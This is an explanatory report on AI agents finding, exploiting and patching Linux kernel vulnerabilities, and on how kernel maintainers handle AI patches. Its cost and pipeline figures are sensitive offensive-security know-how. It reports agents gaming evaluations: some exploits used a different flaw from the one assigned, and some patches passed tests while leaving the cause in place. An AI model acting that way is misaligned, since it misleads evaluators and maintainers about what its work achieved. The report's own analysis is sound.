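These totals don't show how large the kernel gap is. GPT-6 Astra could reach 42.4% by solving 54% of the other cases and no kernel cases. Kernel exploitation also appears to have improved. Experts who tested GPT-6 Astra without safeguards found that it could write exploits that gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems, and Radar Digital credits an OpenAI system with 948 exploits for Linux. Neither result includes a success rate or a comparable figure for applications. The results from May remain the best evidence for comparing the two domains, even though the models tested are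 now several versions old.

### Why reproduction rates can't be subtracted

No single benchmark tests vulnerability reproduction in both kernels and applications, as ExploitGym does for exploitation, so each domain has separate tests. The best known for applications is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025), which covers 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. In the standard version, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw.

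Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. A web summary, also titled *CyberGym*, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. According to Neowin, scores in June 2026 were 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. By September, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its reports because the scores no longer distinguished its models.

CVE-Genie, a system of cooperating agents, has a broader task. It starts from a flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tries to reproduce the flaw. It succeeded on 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%).

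| Test | Software | What the agent starts with | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Kernel | The developer's fix | 56% |
| VEGA | Kernel | A full bug report | 95% |
| CyberGym, Claude Opus 4.5 | Applications | A description and the code | 51% |
| CyberGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Applications | A description and the code | 85.6% |
| CVE-Genie | Various | A catalogue entry | 51% |

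The size and direction of the gap depend on which results are compared. K-Repro's rate on kernel tasks is 30 points below the best CyberGym score. But K-Repro used a model from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from the same period, and K-Repro's rate is five points above its CyberGym score. Comparing VEGA with CVE-Genie would put the kernel score 44 points above the application score.

None of these differences isolates the kernel, because each also contains the effects of the model, the starting information and the choice of bugs. Any of those can be as large as the gap in question:

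- **Model:** the CyberGym score rose by 32 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, on the same bugs.
- **Starting information:** K-Repro's rate fell by 17 points when Pu and colleagues hid the commit messages.
- **Choice of bugs:** the same K-Repro agent reproduced 67% of a set of Syzbot bugs, 11 points more than on KernelCTF.

Success rates can differ widely even between tests that look similar. Like CVE-Genie, *ReproBench* gives its agents little more than a CVE number, and their success rate was 5.3%.

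A proper test would give one current agent kernel bugs and application bugs from similar fuzzers, with descriptions of equal quality. Some of the material already exists, since CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz and Syzbot supplies the kernel equivalent. The main difficulty would be matching the descriptions, because a Syzbot report is a crash log, while a CyberGym description summarizes the flaw.

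Comparing CyberGym with ExploitGym is more informative, because most of ExploitGym's user-space cases come from CyberGym's collection. Claude Opus 4.6 can reproduce 67% of CyberGym's bugs, but it turned only 2.3% of ExploitGym's user-space cases into exploits, even though it was given a working crash for each one. Mythos Preview reproduces 83% and exploited 20.6%. Exploitation also costs more. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym case across all domains, or roughly $260 per success, while K-Repro cost about $7 per kernel bug reproduced. For the models of early 2026, turning a crash into an exploit was a much bigger step than moving from applications to the kernel.

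## Can agents find unknown vulnerabilities in the current kernel?

Agents now find new kernel vulnerabilities in large numbers. In October 2026, an OpenAI system searched the current Linux source and found 948 distinct flaws that let a user with a limited account take full control of the machine. In 2025, Heelan found one new flaw with o3. Other people probably already knew about some of the 948, and nobody knows how many more remain.

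### One file at a time

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, described a simple search for kernel vulnerabilities at a security conference in early 2026. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, a short script went through the kernel's source files one by one. For each file, it restarted the agent, suggested that file as the place to look, and asked for the most serious vulnerability. Changing the file each time kept the agent from reporting the same bug repeatedly.

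It also divided the kernel into pieces a model can handle. Unlike o3 in Heelan's experiment, Claude Code could start from one file and open others as needed.

The flaw that Carlini discussed in most detail is in the kernel's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. In September 2003, a developer gave the server a 112-byte buffer for saved replies, which was enough for every type of reply it saved at the time. The developer planned to add replies about file locks later, but those can be up to 1,056 bytes long, and the buffer stayed the same size. An attacker on another computer could therefore make the server overwrite kernel memory. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to know the maximum length NFS allows for a lock reply.

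Carlini had never found a remotely exploitable bug of this type in Linux before, and now had several. At the time of the article, Carlini had fixed or reported five confirmed vulnerabilities, including two in ksmbd, the file server that Heelan had studied. Carlini had not had time to check several hundred more crashes, which could have included duplicates and harmless bugs, and did not want to send the kernel's maintainers bad reports.

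Carlini also tried two models from the previous year, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 found. This suggests that the model mattered much more than the script, which was only a few lines long.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April

Anthropic tested its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a slightly more elaborate version of this search, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The model first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Agents then worked through the files from the highest rating down, reading the code and running the program to check suspected bugs. Finally, another agent judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

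Without human help, Mythos Preview wrote working Linux exploits for privilege escalation (gaining more rights than an account should have). Some of the exploits involved subtle race conditions. This is a sign of progress, since K-Repro had reproduced only 7 of 24 races with an older model, but Carlini and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. It made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so neither figure is the cost of finding a single flaw.

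Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws partly because a model cannot have memorised them, whereas memorisation could have helped agents on K-Repro and ExploitGym. But nobody knows how many flaws real code contains, so this kind of search can't measure how many the agent missed, as a benchmark of known bugs can.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across many projects, though this figure is partly extrapolated. Professional security reviewers had checked 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them and were within one level for 98%. However, Anthropic sends the bugs that look most severe for review first, so the sample may be a poor guide to how well the model rates less severe ones.

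Fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had a complete fix when Anthropic published the results, so it could not give details of the rest. Instead it published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Once the flaws are fixed, anyone can use the hashes to check that Anthropic had those reports in April. Until then, the hashes do not show that the reported flaws are real.

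### Only a crash counts

VEGA, the agent system that reproduced 95% of the KernelCTF vulnerabilities it was given, also looks for new bugs. It counts a suspected bug only if the agent can use it to crash a real kernel. This excludes convincing but nonexistent bugs that an agent may describe when it misreads the code.

VEGA's developers report that it has found more than 600 bugs and that kernel maintainers have merged 105 of the resulting patches. The merged patches are stronger evidence than the bug count because maintainers outside the team agreed that the code needed changing. However, the number merged could be low simply because review takes time.

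The developers also describe real crashes that do not matter. A crash proves that the kernel has a fault, but not that anyone can gain from it. For example, if a program can crash the kernel only when an administrator runs it, an attacker gains nothing from the bug, because an administrator can already shut the machine down. A crash may also depend on a debugging feature that the test kernel has but ordinary users' kernels do not. Someone who knows how people use the system has to judge such cases.

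A human also still writes the final patch. The crash confirms the bug but shows little about how to fix it, which is also why so many patches on Live-kBench stopped a crash without fixing its cause.

The rule makes VEGA's reports more reliable, but it also makes VEGA miss some flaws, including bugs that never cause a crash and probably many races and driver faults. Reporting unconfirmed suspicions would catch more of these, but someone would have to separate the real bugs from the false positives.

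### OpenAI's results from June to October

OpenAI published four sets of results on kernels in less than five months.

| 2026 | Model | Kernel | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Linux | 24 privilege-escalation exploits | not stated |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Linux | 166 distinct flaws, all exploited | $513,690 |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | unnamed | more than 400 flaws that can lead to privilege escalation | not stated |
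| October | GPT-6 Cyber | Linux | 948 distinct flaws, all exploited | $1,213,430 |

The June figure comes from OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber identified the security-relevant parts of the kernel and flagged hundreds of possible problems. The 24 are the problems for which it automatically produced an exploit. The Hacker News (2026) reports the August figure, which OpenAI gave only for "a popular operating system kernel", so it may not refer to Linux.

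The July and October runs are the best to compare because Radar Digital reports the number of distinct flaws and the cost for both. The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws for 2.4 times the money, so the cost per flaw fell from about $3,100 to $1,280.

The October model also searched a kernel that had received three more months of security fixes. That should have made its task harder, although developers had also added new code. A run that spends more would normally find fewer flaws with each extra dollar, because it finds the easiest ones first. The system may therefore have improved even more than the fall in cost suggests.

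How much of it came from the model is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, while GPT-6 Cyber is specialised for security work, and OpenAI could also have improved the software around the model between the runs. OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, which agrees with Carlini's experience with older versions of Claude.

### The October run, stage by stage

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the October run as a single automatic pipeline for finding, validating, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. "Root" is the Linux administrator account, which controls the whole machine. SecurityLab's *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

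| Stage | Result | Share of the previous number |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst agents flag possible flaws | 2,308 | |
| Agents reproduce them on a running kernel | 1,724 | 74.7% |
| Agents write exploits that gain root | 1,169 | 67.8% |
| Duplicates removed | 948 | 81.1% |

Scout agents first went through the kernel and chose 5,034 areas worth examining, averaging about 560 lines each. Together these areas contained 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. Analyst agents then read the selected code for faulty logic and flagged 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours, or about one for every two areas.

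Dividing the work this way meant that OpenAI's analysts didn't have to read the whole kernel, which Carlini's script had done. But they could find a flaw in the other 93% only if they happened to follow the code there.

**Validation.** Other agents tried to prove that the suspected flaws were real by writing test programs and running them in virtual machines with tools that detect memory errors. This is essentially the same rule as VEGA's. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 flaws, more than the roughly 1,500 findings Syzbot makes in a year, though OpenAI had not yet removed all the duplicates.

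SecurityLab reports that the system lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the other 584 suspected flaws, so some of them may also be real. The analysts were therefore right at least three-quarters of the time.

The agents next tried to exploit the confirmed flaws. They produced 1,169 exploits that gained root and 291 demonstrations of information leaks, in which a program reads kernel memory it should not have access to. At least 264 of the 1,724 reproduced flaws led to neither. Some of those will be real but harmless crashes, but a failed attempt to exploit a flaw does not prove that it is harmless.

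The virtual machines ran an ordinary Linux distribution with its usual defences on. HotHardware's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026) reports that these included random placement of the kernel in memory. About two-thirds of the reproduced flaws led to a root exploit, whereas GPT-5.5 exploited only 4.1% of ExploitGym's kernel cases with defences on. GPT-6 Cyber is a much newer model than GPT-5.5. The scouts had also chosen promising code to begin with, while ExploitGym assigns each agent a bug that may be impossible to exploit.

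OpenAI studied a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. It withheld most of the details for security reasons.

The system drafted a patch for each of the 948 flaws, but OpenAI's researchers still had to review the drafts, and the kernel's maintainers had to accept them. HotHardware therefore overstates the result when it says the system "found and fixed" the flaws.

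*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* gives good reason for that review. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Few patches met that standard. Many closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The six cases were deliberately difficult, so they cannot show how GPT-6 Cyber's 948 drafts would do, but kAgent's patches had the same faults.

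### What $1,280 buys

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits at OpenAI's prices. This total covers every stage, including failed attempts, so it is a better measure of cost than the $50 for the lucky run on OpenBSD.

OpenAI compared it with prizes for similar exploits at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. At those rates, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. The prizes give an idea of what human experts can earn for this work, but the contests would never buy that many kernel exploits at those prices.

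The $1,280 also excludes the cost of building the pipeline and of the researchers' time. Researchers checked the cause of each flaw, the exploit and the proposed patch before sending anything to the maintainers. If that took just one hour per flaw, a single reviewer would need nearly six months for all 948.

### How many of the flaws were distinct, and how many were new?

Several agents can report the same flaw in different words, and one mistake in the code can often be reached in several ways. OpenAI examined the variants and the fixes they required, and reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws. That suggests it counted exploits that needed the same fix as one flaw, which is sensible from a maintainer's point of view. But the total depends on how finely one divides the fixes, since one change can sometimes remove ten related flaws.

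OpenAI found a more serious problem in an early run, where 20 of 200 exploits that gained root used a different flaw from the one assigned to the agent. ExploitGym's judges had caught agents doing the same thing. Each such exploit proves that some flaw exists, but it can make a harmless bug look dangerous and cause one real flaw to be counted many times. OpenAI then tightened its checks. Without that change, the same 10% error rate would have affected about 117 of the 1,169 exploits.

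Not all of the distinct flaws were unknown. By the end of the ten days of running the system and analysing its results, 61 already had a fix in the main Linux source, another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were discussing 299 in public. Together, these 403 flaws made up 43% of the total. Radar Digital notes that Linux developers did some of this work independently, so OpenAI can't take credit for all of it.

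The system discovered at most 545 new flaws if other people had found all 403 first, and all 948 if they had found none. The actual number is probably in between. Even the lower number is far more than was reported for any single search of the kernel before 2026. The overlap should also concern defenders, because if developers are independently finding the same flaws, attackers may be too.

Whatever their exact number, these flaws are local, meaning an attacker needs some access to the machine before using one, for example through a stolen account or a hacked application. The NFS flaw that Carlini found could be attacked over a network, which makes it more dangerous than most of the 948 are individually.

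### What share did the search miss?

A count of discoveries does not show how secure the kernel is, because it leaves out the flaws that the search missed. If Linux had 1,000 flaws of the kind counted in October, OpenAI's system found nearly all of them, and fixing them would make the kernel much safer. If it had 20,000, the same fixes would make little difference to attackers.

The 7% of the code that the analysts examined doesn't give a reliable estimate of the number of exploitable flaws in the whole kernel. They found about one for every 3,000 lines, which would mean about 13,500 in total if the rest of the code were similar. But the scouts had picked the code that looked most likely to contain flaws, so the rest probably has fewer per line. The analysts also surely missed some flaws in the code they did read, which makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

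Ecologists have a better method for counting animals they can't see. They catch some, mark them, release them, and check how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same idea works for two independent searches of the same code. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both, then the total number *N* is roughly:

N ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose another team searched the same kernel and found 500 exploitable flaws. If 250 of them were among OpenAI's 948, the total would be about 948 × 500 / 250, or 1,900, and OpenAI would have found half. If only 50 were, the total would be about 9,500, and OpenAI would have found a tenth.

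The 403 flaws that had become public or received patches cannot replace that second search. Other people knew of some of the flaws OpenAI found, but this count doesn't include the ones they knew of that OpenAI had missed. Comparing the July and October runs would not be ideal either, because similar systems tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes *m* too large and the estimated total too small.

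The number of flaws one run finds can be a misleading guide to how many remain. The July run found 166, and three months later a better model found 948. Even if the 948 included all 166 from July, the other 782 had either escaped the July search or entered the kernel since. There is no sign yet that undiscovered flaws are running out, and another model could well find hundreds more.

Counts from different teams are hard to compare for the same reason. VEGA's count of 600 includes any bug that crashes the kernel, OpenAI's count of 948 includes only flaws that give an attacker root, and Carlini's hundreds of crashes had not been checked. These counts are also not success rates.

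### The load on maintainers

All these reports go to the kernel's maintainers. In September 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, presented a graph of the number of CVEs, or catalogued vulnerabilities, in each release. Linux 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 per release. The number began to climb with Linux 7.0 and has now reached nearly 2,000, an increase that TechSpot (2026) attributes to AI-detected bugs.

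A new version of Linux comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 2,000 CVEs per release is about 30 a day, compared with about eight before. The increase does not mean the kernel has become four times as dangerous, because its developers assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security. Most of those flaws are far less serious than the ones in OpenAI's October run. The count also covers fixed flaws, many of which had gone unnoticed in the code for years.

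Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, says in The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs are duplicates. He blames AI, which lets anyone with a cheap subscription search for bugs. Two people who use the same model on the same file will often get the same answer, and a maintainer has to read both reports to discover that they match.

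The large companies try to do more of the checking themselves. Anthropic has professional reviewers confirm its most severe findings, and researchers at OpenAI reviewed the Linux results before reporting them, according to an Axios article quoted by BeauHD (2026) in *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*. In the wider *Patch the Planet* programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding by hand before a project's maintainers see it. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess severity. OpenAI says this step is necessary because even its best models produce many false positives.

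The bottleneck moves from finding flaws to fixing them. OpenAI sent the kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and left the rest to work on with its partners. By the end of the ten days, 61 fixes had reached the main Linux source, which is fast for kernel development but covers only 6% of the flaws. Automated patch review could speed this up if it proves reliable enough.

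Fixes then have to reach users. Canonical updates Ubuntu's kernels on a two-week cycle. At the current rate, more than 400 new CVEs appear in that time, though many affect drivers or versions that Ubuntu does not use. K-Repro quickly reproduced flaws from published fixes, which suggests that even two weeks is a long time to leave a known flaw unpatched.

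## Can agents write and review systems code?

Agents can write large low-level programs if they have a reliable way to check their work. The best-documented example is a C compiler that Claude agents wrote in early 2026, which can build Linux. New kernel code also has to satisfy human maintainers, who receive more patches than they can comfortably read. Some now get help from an automated reviewer called Sashiko, which found 53% of the bugs in a test on past patches.

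### A compiler for $20,000

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V, and it also compiles QEMU, FFmpeg and several databases.

| | |
|---|---|
| Finished compiler | 100,000 lines |
| Duration | two weeks |
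| Agent sessions | nearly 2,000 |
| Tokens read | 2 billion |
| Tokens written | 140 million |
| Cost | just under $20,000 |

The finished compiler cost 20 cents per line. The agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for each line. A line of code takes perhaps ten tokens, so nearly all of their output was reasoning, commands, and code that they later replaced.

No agent was in charge. Each worked in its own container on its own copy of the code, usually picked the next obvious problem, and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. When a session ended, a script started a new one with no memory of earlier work, so the agents had to keep notes on their progress and failed attempts.

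Carlini specified some of the design at the start and left the details to the agents. Most of the human effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to prevent this. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

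### Checking the compiler against GCC

Compilers are unusually easy to test. Public test suites contain hundreds of small C programs with known results, so each agent could take a different failing test and see immediately whether a change had fixed it. The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of these suites.

A 99% pass rate isn't nearly good enough for compiling the kernel. Even if a compiler translated 99.9% of source files correctly, a kernel built from 3,000 files would contain about three mistranslated ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%. Compiling the kernel is also a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

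Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler already known to build Linux correctly. A script compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the script recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again, to narrow down the fault. Halving the selection each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The random selections let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and finding those pairs took a further search.

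Kernel developers rarely have anything like GCC to compare their work with. A new driver has no second version that is known to be right, and a crash report shows one symptom of a bug but not how the code should behave. The compiler is therefore good evidence that agents can build a large system to a well-tested specification, but weaker evidence about poorly tested work. Even the kernel test was incomplete, because booting Linux runs only some of the kernel's code. If the compiler mistranslated a driver for a device that the test machine lacked, the kernel would still boot.

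The agents had no internet access, but they could still have drawn on code remembered from training. GCC and its main rival, Clang, are open source, so a model trained on public code has very likely seen large parts of both.

### What the compiler could not do

- **Early startup on x86:** Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode there, and limits the code for it to 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it passes this part to GCC.
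- **Final assembly:** the agents' own tools for turning the compiler's output into a finished program were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
- **Speed:** even with every optimisation switched on, the compiled programs are less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.
- **Coverage:** some projects still do not compile.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new changes often broke something else, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. However, the models have improved quickly. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any big project. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

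Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code as an outsider and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*. He predicts that AI will take over much of the work of rewriting and translating existing software, making design and long-term maintenance more important for people. The compiler project supports the prediction about rewriting, since anyone rewriting a program can compare the new version with the old one, as the agents did with GCC.

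### Writing code for the kernel

Some kernel work is also easy to measure. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) uses agents to write schedulers, which decide what program runs next on each processor core. An agent studies a machine's workload and writes a scheduling policy for it. Linux can load the policy while running, using a facility called sched_ext. This facility checks the policy first and returns to the standard scheduler if the new one fails. The language model runs in advance, so it doesn't slow down individual scheduling decisions. A bad policy mostly makes the machine slower, and the agent can measure the slowdown and try to reduce it.

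Open Source Summit's *automating linux kernel analysis* (2026) describes an agent that examined the memory of a crashed kernel and diagnosed a race in which one thread was looking up a block of memory while another was splitting it. The agent cited the contents of processor registers and data structures as evidence. Reproducing the crash was difficult and required changing the kernel to lengthen the period in which the race could occur.

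The agent's patch had some success in internal tests, and the engineers posted it for comment. The comments were helpful, but a different fix eventually solved the problem. The agent would get no credit for this case on a benchmark that counted merged patches, although its diagnosis may have saved the engineers a lot of time.

### How Sashiko examines a patch

Linux developers send most patches to public mailing lists, where other developers comment on them before a maintainer accepts or rejects them. Sashiko, a tool that the kernel developer Roman Gushchin announced in 2026, monitors these lists and reviews new patches automatically.

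Sashiko uses a language model to examine each patch in several stages, which cover the overall design, security, concurrency, and the use of memory and other resources. The model also receives written guidance on the part of the kernel that the patch changes. Chris Mason, another kernel developer, wrote the first version of this guidance, which is publicly available.

In the imaginary network driver, a resource check could find the original use-after-free error, and a concurrency check could find the race that remains after the driver cancels the timer. Because Sashiko reads the code, it doesn't have to trigger the race within its narrow timing window.

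### Half of the bugs that people missed

Gushchin tested Sashiko, a patch-review system, on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. When developers fix a bug, they usually name the change that caused it in a line marked "Fixes", so a tester can go back to that change and check whether an automatic reviewer would have caught the bug. According to *The Sashiko patch-review system*, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, and Gushchin had not removed hard cases from the set.

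With 1,000 bugs, chance alone makes the 53% figure uncertain by only about three percentage points either way. But the figure doesn't show how Sashiko compares with human reviewers, because the test includes only bugs that they missed. Sashiko's documentation suggests that, because reviewers missed all 1,000, Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. However, the bugs that reviewers do catch never reach the kernel, so they aren't in the test, and Sashiko might miss many of them. The result is good evidence that Sashiko would be useful alongside human reviewers, but it is no evidence that it could replace them.

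False alarms are harder to measure, because someone has to read each comment and decide whether it is right. According to Sashiko's documentation, the false alarm rate is "well within" 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks, and most false alarms are a grey area. The documentation also includes a warning that Sashiko may find different bugs, or none, when it reviews the same patch again.

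Maintainers of the kernel's memory-management code disagreed about how noisy Sashiko's reviews are, according to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026). Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for patches to that code, and pointed out that about 60% of its reviews found actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, and that the rate per comment was worse. Stoakes and others thought the extra comments added to the burden on already overworked maintainers.

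The two rates can differ widely. Suppose each review makes four comments, and each comment independently has a one in five chance of being right. Then 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of reviews would contain at least one real bug, although 80% of the comments would be wrong. Even if Morton's figure is accurate, a maintainer could still spend most of the time on false alarms. Whether the reviews are worth that time depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad comment and how much damage a missed bug would do.

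### Several models on every patch

Linux kernel networking developers have more than one model review each patch to try to reduce false alarms. Meta pays for the models. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, wrote in the kernel's commit log in August 2026 that using more than one model eliminates some hallucinations.

Combining two models' reviews involves a trade-off between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms. Suppose each model finds 53% of bugs and they make mistakes independently. Reporting only what both models flag would remove many false alarms but lower the detection rate to 28%. Reporting everything either model flags would raise the rate to 78% but include the false alarms of both. Real models tend to miss the same bugs, so the detection rate would change less in either case.

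Even accurate reviews can create more work. Kicinski wrote that some of the kernel's networking interfaces have always had races, especially in rare events such as hardware errors, and that language models have made these races impossible to ignore. A model may correctly flag such a race in a new patch, but the patch's developer often can't fix it without redesigning other people's code.

Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They had merged 648 patches for the next release, and a third to a half of these looked like low-priority fixes and cleanups produced with AI. Kicinski planned to give models more of the routine work, such as tracking patches and editing commit messages. Models might also apply patches that a trusted person has already reviewed.

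### The kernel's rules on AI

At a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the first version came out with Linux 7.0. The current rules allow AI-generated code but hold a person responsible for it (Linux kernel documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*). That person has to review the code, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit it. An AI agent must not add this line.

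The rules are stricter for an assistant that looks for bugs:

1. It must try to write a program that demonstrates any non-trivial bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real.
2. It must write a fix.
3. It must build the fix and check that it works, either with the same program or through a complete new analysis.
4. It must state clearly what it could not build, test or reproduce.
5. It must leave the result for a person to review, and never send anything itself.

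According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Its rationale for the second step is that an AI assistant able to find a bug can also fix it, except in a few very rare cases. That is more optimistic than the evidence from Live-kBench, where the best agent matched the developer's fix for only a fifth of the crashes. The third step would also let through a patch that merely hides the crash, so much depends on how carefully the person reads the patch before sending it.

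### Should contributors disclose that they used AI?

The first rules called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the AI tool's name and model version. In the July 2026 patch *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the name with "LLM", arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. The change went into Linux 7.3.

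A day after Brauner's proposal, Jeff Layton suggested dropping the tag altogether. Many people left it out, and Layton thought it was unclear why the project was collecting the information. Another developer noted in the mailing-list discussion of Brauner's patch that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny having used a model and nobody can definitively prove otherwise.

Levin made a similar proposal in October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the tag by then, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had previously wanted to keep the tag, now supported removing it. The tag no longer appears in the rules.

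Contributors should still disclose their use of AI. Laurent Pinchart pointed out in a July 2026 reply to Layton that another document in the kernel's rules asks for this, and the October proposal did not change that document. According to a report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026) on the blog LPAR, maintainers agreed that the disclosure belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can see it there when it is useful, but it does not become part of the kernel's permanent history.

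### Maintainers who welcome AI and those who object

Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into Linux, sees AI as one more tool. In the October discussion, Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI are worth having even if some people ignore them. Torvalds answered that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. He sarcastically proposed banning compilers so that everyone would have to prove they understood their code by writing it in assembly language.

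The comparison with compilers is only partly fair. Developers seldom need to check a mature compiler's output because it is almost always correct, but someone has to read a language model's code because it can look plausible and be wrong. Torvalds does not dispute that developers must understand what they submit, but the rule is hard to apply when a maintainer can't tell whether the sender has read the patch.

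Those in favour of using agents for kernel work can point to practical results. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in one release, the kernel's BPF subsystem received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A bug report that comes with a good fix is much less work for maintainers than a report alone. Torvalds has also posted an AI-assisted patch that ran 23 times as fast in a synthetic test, though such tests can exaggerate the benefit in ordinary use.

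The main objection is that AI has made patches take much less effort to write but not much less to review. Netdev's *new age tooling bof*, the programme of a session at a Linux networking conference, lists a talk that calls this a "cost asymmetry" and examines what went wrong with one set of AI-generated patches. Another talk there proposes a series of checks for any patch, written with or without AI. According to its abstract, these would remove the 80% of submissions in which the bug does not exist, the explanation is invented or nobody has tested the patch. One reviewer of memory-management code has stepped down over the number of bad AI patches, complaining that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

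Other objections are legal. In the United States, purely AI-generated work has no copyright protection, and the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the parts of a mixed work that a person wrote. LPAR argues that without tags nobody will be able to identify those parts of Linux, so the project could no longer enforce its licence, which requires companies that distribute modified versions to share their source code. LPAR acknowledges that courts have not settled the question. The risk seems smaller for existing code than LPAR suggests, because people wrote most of the kernel before language models could have helped, and its public history shows when each line was added. A company that wanted to avoid the licence would have to replace all of that code.

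LPAR also warns that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether AI was responsible. The old tag would not have helped much. Suppose that 40% of changes involved AI but only 10% were tagged. A third of the untagged changes would then involve AI too, and the developers who followed the rule might be the more careful ones, so comparing the bug rates of tagged and untagged changes could easily mislead. Removing the tag therefore loses little reliable information, but it leaves the project without a way to find out whether AI-assisted changes cause more bugs than others. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) notes that most other open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, and calls the kernel's approach an interesting experiment.
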